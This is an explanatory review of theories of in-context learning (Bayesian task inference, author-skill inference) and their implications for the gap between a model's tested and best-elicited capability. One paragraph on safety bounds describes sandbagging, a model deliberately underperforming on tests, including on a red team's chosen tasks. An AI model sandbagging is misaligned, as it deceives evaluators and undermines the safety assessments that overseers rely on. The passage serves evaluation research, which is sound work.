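# Theories of in-context learning and what they predict about elicited model capability

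## In-context learning and the problem of measuring capability with a prompt

A language model can pick up a task from its prompt (the text it receives as input) without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, if a user types three English sentences with their French translations and then a fourth English sentence, the model will usually continue with the French for the fourth. This makes a model's capability hard to measure. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, measures how well a model performs with a particular prompt. The same model will often score higher with a different prompt, more examples or further training.

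Results on MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to compute clinical values from patient notes, show how large the effect can be. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on it with the usual prompt from HELM, an evaluation framework behind several public leaderboards, and with four alternatives. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, scored 21.0% with the usual prompt, which asks for no reasoning, and 35.3% when told to reason step by step. OpenAI's o3 Mini, which was already trained to reason before answering, went from 34.0% to 34.7% under its best prompt. Claude's final lead of 0.6 points is well within the margin of error (about three points either way), so the safe reading is that its 13-point deficit disappeared. Across seven benchmarks, the best prompt added about six points on average, and the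 ranking of the models changed on five of them.

### Models, prompts and training

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) writes this as

$$P(x_t \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_1$ to $x_{t-1}$ are the tokens so far and $\theta$ stands for the weights. To produce text, a program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The prompt is part of the sequence so far, so it can change the output a great deal while $\theta$ stays as it was.

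In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives as much probability as possible to each actual next token in a very large body of text, mostly web pages. A base model has had only this training, and it continues text whether or not the continuation is useful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and scraps of what looks like an online encyclopedia. Tülu 3 405B, the same base model with further training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms and stopped.

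Wrong answers from a base model are hard to interpret. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) points out that textbooks sometimes print a mistaken solution in order to explain the mistake, and it reports finding such passages in a real pretraining corpus. A base model that reads a question followed by the word "Answer" may therefore continue with a wrong answer and an explanation of why it is wrong. Chan and colleagues draw the strong conclusion that tests of base models tell us little about how language models in general reason. It is harder to dispute the weaker conclusion that a model can give a wrong answer to a question it has the knowledge to answer correctly.

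Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training it. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which produces an instruction-tuned model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that this method keeps the pretraining objective of predicting the next token but applies it to instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning instead scores responses the model generates and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a second model that has learned to predict which responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they come from a check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right.

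An evaluator can also find out what a model is capable of by fine-tuning it, in the broad sense of any further training that changes the weights. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, reduces the computing resources this takes. It freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to each layer. For GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable values by a factor of up to 10,000.

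OpenAI's GPT-3 brought in-context learning to wide notice. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested the model with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no demonstrations (worked examples that show an input and its output). A one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit in the context window, usually 10 to 100 for GPT-3. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model had to answer without looking anything up, accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Larger models tended to gain more from demonstrations than smaller ones.

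Demonstrations mattered less in tests that Aali and colleagues ran five years later. Once the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, using software to search for good demonstrations (and, in one version, better instructions) raised the average score only from 66.2% to 66.3%. The software could use at most three demonstrations, though, so the tests don't show how much dozens would help.

### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

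Elicitation is any procedure meant to get a model's best performance on a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques besides better prompts. An evaluator can give the model tools such as a command line, generate several answers and choose the best, or put the model inside a scaffold, a program that calls it repeatedly and guides it through the steps of a task. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

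The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under one prompt and the best score that any tried method reaches on the same model. Let $S(e)$ be the score with method $e$, let $e_0$ be the original prompt, and let $E$ be the set of methods tried, including $e_0$. Then

$$\text{gap} = \max_{e \in E} S(e) - S(e_0).$$

For few-shot prompts, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the score as an average over both questions and possible demonstrations. A benchmark run with one fixed set of demonstrations only estimates that average. If an evaluator tries many prompts and keeps the highest score, the gain will reflect some luck as well as real improvement.

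Apart from such luck, adding a method to $E$ can raise the maximum but never lower it. The gap is therefore always relative to the methods someone has tried, and nobody observes the true ceiling.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with far more tokens than published evaluations usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points on average. On FrontierMath, a tenfold increase added 11.7 points, though the sample had only 12 problems and the models differed widely. The extra tokens added only 0.3 points on a medical benchmark and on one of two software benchmarks. On the other software benchmark, TerminalBench, all six models were still improving when they reached the limit of 10 million tokens, so the study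 did not find where their scores level off.

Some of these gains depend on a generous scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of up to 999 submissions in a run was correct. In half of the exam runs, the model was also told after each submission whether it was correct. The gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. A user with no answer key would have to choose among the model's submissions, and would probably see a gain of less than 8.3 points.

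The scaffold alone can matter as much. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder of the two levels tested, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 points between the best and worst scaffolds, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. The worst scaffold also had different tools, which may explain part of the difference. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to the scaffold. But with the spoiled runs excluded, the strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most from a better scaffold at the harder level, so there is little reason to expect elicitation gaps to close by themselves as models improve.

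Readers of research papers often cannot tell which conditions produced a score. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the full texts they examined on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether that mode was on. They argue that when a paper omits such conditions, its claim about capability is really a claim about one testing configuration.

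### What a bound is for

Safety assessments often need a limit that a model's performance will not exceed in use. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* accordingly defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on the performance a model might achieve in deployment. The best measured score is, luck aside, a lower bound on what the model can do. Treating it as an upper bound takes a further argument, which depends on what might elicit better performance than the evaluator did.

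One possibility is human-bounding elicitation, which sets an upper bound on what a user could get from the model by prompting it, building a scaffold around it or fine-tuning it. A red team, a group of testers who play the part of attackers, stands in for the users, and the bound is sound if the team is at least as capable as the people it represents. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than the lone terrorists it represents. The bound goes out of date when somebody publishes a better scaffold or training recipe, because the same people can then do more harm with the same weights, and the developer has to repeat the test.

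An unusual input in deployment may also unlock behaviour that never appeared in testing, even if nobody is trying to extract it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what the model might do in that case. The most worrying case is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A larger red team offers limited reassurance, since the model might hold back on exactly the tasks the team uses. The evaluator can instead fine-tune the model on similar tasks, but must then argue that any underperformance would also have appeared during that training, and that the training would have removed it.

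### Bayes' rule and log odds

A theory of how a model's behaviour depends on its context would make both kinds of bound easier to set. In one family of theories, the model infers from the prompt which task the text comes from and continues accordingly. *In-Context Learning, In Context*, The Gradient's review of the early research, describes this as locating something the model acquired in training. The task is latent, meaning the text doesn't have to name it, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to reason about such unobserved causes.

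For a latent task $T$ and a demonstration $D$, the rule is

$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid T)\,P(T)}{\sum_{T'} P(D \mid T')\,P(T')}.$$

$P(T)$ is the prior, the task's weight before the demonstration. $P(D \mid T)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the demonstration if that task produced it. $P(T \mid D)$ is the posterior, the task's weight after the demonstration. The sum in the denominator runs over all candidate tasks and makes the posterior weights add up to one.

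Suppose that 90% of lists pairing countries with cities give the capital and 10% give the largest city, so the two tasks have priors of 0.9 and 0.1. A prompt opens with "Turkey: Istanbul". The capital is Ankara, but people sometimes get this wrong, so assume that this entry appears in a list of capitals with probability 0.1 and in a list of largest cities with probability 0.9. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.09 for both tasks, so each has a posterior probability of 0.5.

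If the next line begins with "Canada", a model that follows the rule will split its probability about equally between Ottawa and Toronto. On a benchmark of largest cities, it would miss about half of the questions where the capital and largest city differ, even if it had learned all the answers in training.

The arithmetic gets simpler with odds, the ratio of one task's weight to the other's. The odds for largest cities start at 1 to 9, the demonstration multiplies them by 9, and they come out even. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With $B$ for largest cities and $A$ for capitals,

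$$\log \frac{P(B \mid D)}{P(A \mid D)} = \log \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} + \log \frac{P(D \mid B)}{P(D \mid A)}.$$

In natural logarithms, the prior contributes −2.2 and the demonstration +2.2, so the log odds are 0, or even odds. If the demonstrations are independent of each other once the task is fixed, each adds its own term. A second demonstration as informative as the first ("Brazil: São Paulo", say) brings the log odds to 2.2 and the weight on largest cities to 90%. A third brings them to 4.4 and the weight to nearly 99%. The same step in log odds therefore changes the probability much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

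On this account, a better prompt should help a model that scores badly because it gives the wanted task too little weight. If the model has never learned the task, shifting weight between tasks will not help. Zhou and colleagues also survey rival theories, in which the model runs something like a learning algorithm as it reads, so demonstrations might teach it a new rule. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that left open which kind of theory is right. If a model does infer its task from the prompt, can anyone predict the size of its elicitation gap before trying the better methods?

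## How predicting text leads a model to infer the task

A language model can infer tasks even if no developer trains it to. Its training text comes from many sources, such as different tasks, topics or kinds of author. A model that predicts this text as well as possible will behave as if it were working out which source it is reading. The argument rests on how developers score predictions during pretraining and assumes nothing about what goes on inside the model.

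### From log loss to Bayes' rule

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give the argument in its general form. Suppose that each training text comes from a latent task $\tau$ with prior probability $P(\tau)$. The whole body of text is then a mixture, in which a text of $N$ tokens has probability

$$\xi(x_{1:N}) = \int P(x_{1:N} \mid \tau)\,P(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

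Pretraining minimises log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual text. On average over the mixture, the log loss of a model $\pi_\theta$ exceeds the lowest possible loss by

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log \pi_\theta(x_{1:N})] - \mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log \xi(x_{1:N})] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \ge 0.$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the mixture and is zero only when the two are the same. The second term on the left does not depend on the weights, so minimising log loss is the same as minimising this divergence.

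A model that brought the divergence to zero would predict each token exactly as the mixture does:

$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\,P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\,d\tau.$$

Here $x_{<n}$ is the text so far. Statisticians call the average of the predictions under each task, weighted by the task's posterior probability, the posterior predictive distribution.

In the earlier example of city lists, when the first line is "Turkey: Istanbul", a line that begins with "Canada" continues about equally often with Ottawa and with Toronto. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average log loss of 0.69 on that token. A model that ignores the first line and gives Ottawa 0.9 and Toronto 0.1 has a loss of 1.20. Training therefore pushes the model to treat the first line as evidence.

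The model's predictions only have to approximate those Bayes' rule would give, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The model need not store a list of priors or apply the rule to them. It might approximate these predictions by running something like a learning algorithm as it reads, so the log-loss argument does not rule out the rival theories of in-context learning.

The result assumes that the model has enough capacity to represent the mixture, that training converges, and that the text the model reads is like its training text. Genewein and colleagues accept that the largest current models may not meet these conditions, but expect models to come closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve. That is plausible for ordinary text. But log loss is an average, and a kind of prompt that hardly ever occurs in training text contributes almost nothing to it, so a model can have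 a very low loss and still predict badly after such a prompt.

Small models can come close to the ideal in artificial tasks. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with about 2.7 million weights. In one task, every sequence followed a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. About $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such pairings exist, far too many to memorise from 100,000 training sequences. After seeing 15 pairs, an ideal predictor would spread its probability evenly over the five remaining outputs. On inputs that had not yet appeared in the sequence, the transformer's divergence from the exact Bayesian answer averaged only 0.0008, measured on the same scale as the 0.51 in the cities example.

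### Prompts that do not look like training text

A few-shot prompt strings together unrelated examples in a way that few documents do, so even an ideal predictor of ordinary text might infer the wrong task from it. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked out when such a predictor would still identify the right task.

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" (Xie et al., 2021) assumes that each pretraining document comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple text generator that moves through a series of hidden states. Each state depends only on the one before it and determines how probable each token is. A latent concept $\theta$ sets the probabilities of moving from one state to another and stays the same throughout a document. In short biographies, for example, a name usually leads to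 a nationality and then to an occupation. To continue a document well, a language model has to infer the document's concept.

The prompt consists of $n$ independent examples, all from the same concept $\theta^*$, followed by a test input. Each example has $k$ tokens, the last of which is the output, and a delimiter such as a line break separates it from the next. One such prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", and should continue with "Polish". Each example could appear in a biography, but the transitions between examples are unnatural, since "German" would rarely come just before "Mahatma Gandhi" in a real one. The prompt as a whole is therefore improbable even under the right concept.

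Let $S_n$ stand for the examples and $x$ for the test input. The ideal predictor's probability for an answer $y$ is the posterior predictive distribution, which Xie and colleagues rewrite as

$$p(y \mid S_n, x) \propto \int p(y \mid S_n, x, \theta)\, \exp\!\big(n \cdot r_n(\theta)\big)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta,$$

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(S_n, x \mid \theta)}{p(S_n, x \mid \theta^*)}.$$

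The quantity $r_n(\theta)$ is the average evidence per example for concept $\theta$ over the right one, measured in log odds. For the right concept it is zero, so the exponential term equals 1. If $r_n$ settles at a negative number for a wrong concept, the term shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. If that number is −0.5, for instance, the term is about 0.007 after 10 examples and 0.00005 after 20. Once the term is close to zero for every wrong concept, only the right one affects the answer.

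Whether $r_n$ becomes negative depends on the joins. Because the delimiter marks where each example ends, Xie and colleagues could split the likelihood of the prompt into one factor per example, with a limited error at each join. In the limit of many examples, this gives

$$r_n(\theta) < -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) + \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

$\mathrm{KL}_j$ measures how much the prompt's distribution for the $j$-th token of an example differs from the prediction of concept $\theta$. The two error terms account for the unusual way examples begin and for differences in how concepts treat delimiters. Xie and colleagues call the right concept distinguishable if, for every wrong concept, the sum of the KL terms exceeds the two error terms combined. They prove in Theorem 1 that, under this condition, the predictor's error falls to the lowest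 possible level as the number of examples goes to infinity.

Each new example adds a join, so the error grows along with the signal. If the signal is too weak, more examples of the same kind may not help, but longer examples might, because they add signal without adding joins. If a score levels off as shots are added, an evaluator therefore cannot conclude that the model has reached the limit of its capability.

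The condition can fail when a wrong concept is very similar to the right one, but the two then make similar predictions, so confusing them adds limited error. Xie and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, the bound on this extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$ as the example length $k$ grows. The inputs therefore help to identify the task even apart from the outputs paired with them.

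They also ran a small check on GPT-3 with LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can complete a passage. With five examples of 200 to 300 characters, accuracy was 69.8%. Five examples of 500 to 600 characters raised it to 70.7%, even though the test passages were all short. Repeating the five short examples to match the length of the longer prompt gave 69.6%, while ten different short examples gave 71.4%. The differences are in the direction the theory predicts but are too small to be strong evidence for it.

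### Experiments on an artificial language

To test whether trained networks behave like the theory's ideal predictor, Xie and colleagues built an artificial dataset called GINC. Each hidden state combines one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a fixed table maps the combination to a token. A concept sets how likely each property is to follow another. They generated 1,000 pretraining documents, about 10 million tokens in total, from an equal mixture of five concepts. The prompts had 0 to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. The correct answer was always the most probable next token under the prompt's concept, so randomness in the text did not limit the score.

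Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. The next table shows results for the 50-token vocabulary with 64 examples of 10 tokens each. Validation loss is the log loss on documents held back from training, and the ranges are 95% intervals. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary.

| Model | Validation loss | Accuracy with 64 examples |
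|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% ± 5.7 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% ± 7.1 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% ± 3.4 |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% ± 1.1 |

Xie and colleagues point out that the 16-layer transformer beat the 12-layer one although both had the same validation loss. The intervals overlap, however, and with a vocabulary of 150 tokens both models scored about 98%. The LSTM is better evidence, because its accuracy was more than 10 points higher than that of the two larger transformers despite a slightly worse validation loss. Two models can therefore predict ordinary text about equally well and still get very different scores from the same prompt. This makes sense if prompts are unlike training text, because the loss is then a poor guide to how a model handles them.

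The LSTM's lead probably depends on the simplicity of GINC, where the same five concepts recur throughout training. When Agarwal and colleagues gave networks sequences that each came from a new hidden Markov model, transformers tracked the hidden states accurately but LSTMs failed to.

In-context learning required training on a mixture of concepts. When Xie and colleagues trained a transformer on a single concept, adding examples to the prompt did not improve its accuracy. In-context learning also failed after training on random transitions, even though that data included every possible pair of neighbouring tokens.

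The model failed again when the prompts came from five new concepts absent from pretraining. In that case a low score reflects a real limit of the model, and none of the prompts tried, with up to 64 examples, overcame it. The concepts in GINC's training data are known, but someone testing a commercial model usually does not know what its training data contained. They therefore cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model has not learned the task or has failed to recognise it.

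### The order and number of examples

Xie and colleagues also took ten sets of four examples and tested the 4-layer transformer on all 24 orderings of each set. Within a set, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points. If the examples were independent of each other given the task, their order would not affect an ideal predictor. In GINC the joins create some dependence, so order could matter even to an ideal predictor. The small network's mistakes may also account for much of the variation, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

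Recent models still depend on the order of examples, though apparently much less than earlier ones. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Reordering the examples changed accuracy with an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, compared with 2.25 points for replacing them. If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2.0 implies a difference of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orderings. Larger models were somewhat less sensitive to order, but GPT-5 nano was more sensitive than most of the open models.

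A score from one ordering can thus understate what the model would achieve with the same examples in another order. Finding a better order takes fairly little computation. On classification tasks, Li and colleagues tried 128 orderings on a separate set of questions, and the one that did best there reached about 99% of the accuracy of the best ordering on the test itself. The best orders did not carry over between two sets of mathematics problems, so an evaluator would have to repeat the search for each benchmark.

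In some versions of GINC, accuracy fell below its zero-shot level with the first examples and recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues saw this when they used 12 concepts and made the transitions between properties less random. They suggest that the unfamiliar prompt format initially interferes with the model's predictions. If so, a one-shot or few-shot score may be lower than the zero-shot score on a task the model can already do well.

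In studies of newer models, examples also helped little or lowered accuracy. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that for recent strong models, worked examples with reasoning rarely beat a zero-shot prompt and served mainly to show the expected output format. *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning on absurd versions of real-world problems, found that few-shot prompts lowered accuracy in nearly all the models it covered. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 100% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules of the problem.

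Adding examples to a prompt can help one model and hurt another. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), a benchmark on images of materials, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 52.17% on one group of questions without examples and 73.52% with 16. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open Chinese model, did worse with examples. Evaluators have to test each model both with and without examples because it is hard to guess whether they will help.

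### Choosing examples that reveal the task

If demonstrations work by identifying a task, the best ones should identify it most clearly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, used this idea to develop a method for choosing demonstrations. They doubted that results about hidden Markov models extend to natural language, so they assumed only that an answer depends on the input, a latent task variable and some noise. Under this assumption, they proved that a model that infers the task from demonstrations can never classify better than one that knows the task for certain.

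They added that the two are equally accurate only if the posterior probability of the right task is 1. That seems too strong, because a classifier outputs the most probable label, and the right label can be the most probable even when that probability is well below 1.

Wang and colleagues first added ten new tokens per task to the vocabulary of GPT-2 Large, a model with under a billion parameters. They tuned only the vectors that represent these tokens, until the tokens led the model to do the task. The tuned tokens stood in for the latent task. The researchers then scored 100 candidate demonstrations by how probable the tokens became after each one, and put the top four into the prompt.

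The same four demonstrations also worked for other models. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models and eight text-classification datasets, they raised accuracy by an average of 12.5% over random demonstrations. When the researchers replaced the tuned tokens with random ones, the gain disappeared, which suggests that the tuned tokens carried information about the task.

Wang and colleagues then tried GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, and used Meta's Llama 2 7B to choose the demonstrations. Accuracy rose from 11.4% with random demonstrations to 19.3% with the chosen ones for Llama 2 7B itself, from 50.2% to 54.3% for the much larger Llama 2 70B, and from 76.5% to 81.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test used only 200 problems, so the two smaller gains could be partly luck.

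Models of that period therefore often scored well below what they could have with four better demonstrations when the demonstrations were chosen at random. The gain from choosing better demonstrations may be much smaller today. In tests by Aali and colleagues, searching for demonstrations improved scores very little once the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

The order of the chosen demonstrations made little difference on most of the datasets. Wang and colleagues suspected that order matters only when the demonstrations are poorly chosen. The later results of Li and colleagues do not settle this, because that team did not select demonstrations for how well they reveal the task.

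### Errors with a finite number of examples

Xie and colleagues' main theorem concerns an infinite number of examples, whereas real prompts often contain fewer than ten. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, derived results for finite numbers. In their setting, the model has to predict numerical outputs, and each prompt comes from one of $T$ types of task, such as fitting a straight line or fitting a curve. They split the expected squared error of a model $M$ into two parts:

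$$R(M) = R_{\text{BG}}(M) + R_{\text{PV}}.$$

The Bayes gap, $R_{\text{BG}}$, measures how far the model's predictions are from those of an ideal Bayesian predictor. Better pretraining can reduce it. The posterior variance, $R_{\text{PV}}$, is the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor would have given the prompt, and only more information in the prompt can reduce it. Nobody can compute the ideal prediction for a real language model, so a single score does not show how much of the error comes from each.

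Wakayama and Suzuki also proved that uncertainty about the type of task disappears quickly. After $k$ examples, its contribution to the error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\, e^{-Dk/2} + (T-1)\, e^{-Ck},$$

where $\alpha$ is the prior probability of the right type, $D$ is the least average evidence that an example gives against any wrong type, and $C$ is a rate that also depends on how noisy this evidence is. Because both terms fall exponentially, a rare task does not need many more examples than a common one. If the right type is already rare and becomes a hundred times rarer, about $9/D$ further examples bring the first term back to the same size.

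In Wakayama and Suzuki's experiments with a GPT-2-style network on artificial data, about three examples were often enough to identify the type of task. They conclude that few-shot benchmarks mainly test whether a model can identify the task, and that testing how well it learns within the task requires longer prompts. If this holds for language models, a low few-shot score may partly reflect uncertainty about the task that a clear instruction could remove, though the experiments used no instructions.

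Two further results limit how much harm can result when prompts differ from the training data. Wakayama and Suzuki show that if the distribution of inputs changes, the Bayes gap changes by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the old and new distributions. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) gives a similar limit for a change in the distribution of tasks. Neither result shows that a given mismatch will do any harm. To apply them to a commercial model, an evaluator would need to know the distribution of tasks in its training text.

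In all of these accounts, pretraining fixes the prior. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) instead trained a small transformer to take its prior from the prompt. The prompt contained 20 related datasets, with 50 data points each, followed by the examples for the target task. On linear regression, the model's predictions closely matched those of a standard statistical method that was given the same data and the correct form of the prior. Zhu and colleagues trained their network specifically for this, so it remains open whether an ordinary language model uses the earlier parts of a long prompt in the same way. If it does, placing related tasks before a test question could raise the score even when they contain no examples of the task itself.

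### Where real text and prompts break the assumptions

The theory fits some kinds of data well. *TabMosaic* (2026), a paper on models for tables, notes that the rows of a table are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same unknown process and their order carries no information. Wakayama and Suzuki make the same assumption about the examples in a prompt. The assumption is reasonable for randomly chosen demonstrations, but not for a conversation or a worked solution, where each step depends on the one before. A hidden Markov model allows order to matter, but its next state depends only on the current one, whereas real documents refer back to names, definitions and arguments from many pages earlier.

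Xie and colleagues also assume that the prompt's concept is among those in the pretraining data. This is probably true for a broad concept such as "answer questions", but it is much less clear for a benchmark built around a new file format or a newly invented game. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could handle such a task by combining things it knows if it had learned general operations such as copying and reordering. But their theorems do not cover that case, and their networks failed on new concepts. Genewein and colleagues use the Bayesian account to work out which targets no prompt can reach.

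The delimiters in real prompts may also break the assumption that no delimiter is much more probable under one concept than under another. A line break may satisfy this assumption, but labels such as "Question" and "Answer" probably do not, because they are common in exams and web forums and rare in research papers. On the inference account, such labels are evidence about the source of the text, so changing only the format could change the score.

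Most evaluations today also use instructions and post-trained models. An instruction can name the task, while the prompts that Xie, Wang and their colleagues studied contain only examples. Post-training departs further from the theory, because the log-loss argument applies to training that rewards accurate prediction of text. Reinforcement learning optimizes a different objective, so the resulting model may no longer match the mixture of sources in its pretraining text, even if the base model did.

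## Inferring the kind of author and its level of skill

A text gives evidence about its author. If a forum post on medicine confuses viruses with bacteria, its next claim is more likely to be wrong than the next claim in a textbook. A model that predicts text well should therefore infer how much the author knows, as well as what the task is. Its score on a test would then depend partly on how skilled the prompt's author seems.

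### Andreas's account of authors

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, treats text as the work of agents who have beliefs $B$ about the world and desires $D$ about how it should be. An agent forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance $U$:

$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p(I \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p(U \mid I).$$

The training data contain only what authors wrote, but a model can predict the rest of a text better if it infers the author's beliefs and aims from the opening. Andreas gives the example of a text that opens with evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so to predict the next sentence a model needs some idea of what else such a person would believe. Andreas claims that language models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs and aims, and that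 these affect what the models write next.

To illustrate both claims, Andreas made up an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes a different set, and type O believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements by one author. Andreas trained a small LSTM on 10,000 articles with no information about who wrote them. A linear classifier then predicted the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. This is about as good as possible if each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, because one type-O author in 16 will take the first five statements from a single set and cannot yet be recognised as type O.

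Andreas also steered the network by setting its initial state to the average for type-A articles. It then wrote as a type-A author 89% of the time and as a type-O author the rest of the time.

The second example, from real text, is an LSTM that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. One of its 4,096 neurons predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. When the researchers fixed that neuron at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

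Neither network had to represent how skilled an author was. Andreas sampled text from a version of GPT-3 using prompts that come closer to requiring this. In one, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model's continuation correctly predicted that both would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, and then explained why this was wrong. The model could therefore write a wrong answer for a character even when it had the knowledge to correct it.

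### From author types to a score

Andreas does not discuss test scores, but the account makes a prediction about them if authors differ in skill. Suppose an evaluator draws an answer at random from the model's distribution. This is equivalent to picking an author type $a$ with probability $P(a \mid c)$, its posterior weight given the prompt $c$, and then answering as that type would. If $q_a$ is the accuracy of type $a$, the expected score is

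$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_a P(a \mid c)\, q_a.$$

If novices, average authors and experts have weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and accuracies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the score is 0.06 + 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.45. Adding a passage to the prompt that an expert is ten times as likely to write as either of the others raises the weight on experts from 0.10 to 0.53 and the score to 0.66. If an expert is instead a hundred times as likely to write it, the score reaches 0.86. More evidence of this kind brings the score closer to 0.9, the experts' accuracy, but never past it.

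In this example, author inference can account for an elicitation gap of up to 0.45. The gap would be smaller if experts were common in the training text or only slightly better than everyone else. The accuracies also depend on what the model has learned, since $q_a$ measures how well the model can imitate an author.

### Why the best author is not a ceiling

The limit of 0.9 applies only to answers drawn directly from the model's distribution. Evaluators often lower the temperature, which shifts sampling towards the most probable tokens. Near temperature zero, the model almost always outputs the most probable token.

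In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied when a model that imitates several experts can outperform the best of them. They prove that it cannot do so by plain sampling if every expert is equally likely to answer every question, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. They leave open what happens if experts mostly answer the questions they know best. At a low temperature, the model can outperform the best expert because sampling then works like a majority vote, which can cancel out the experts' individual mistakes.

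Suppose the test in the example has four options per question and each type's accuracy is the same on every question. The right answer then always has a probability of 0.45. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, each has a probability of about 0.18, so a model at temperature zero is always right and beats the expert. But if everyone who is wrong shares the same misconception, their wrong answer has a probability of 0.55 and the model is always wrong. The passage that raised the sampled score from 0.45 to 0.66 would make no difference in the first case but would raise the score from 0 to 1 in the second.

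Zhang and colleagues tested their theory with chess. They trained transformers with 50 million weights on records of online games between players below a certain rating. Near temperature zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were less varied, so a vote would remove fewer individual errors, and they did find less variety in that dataset's moves.

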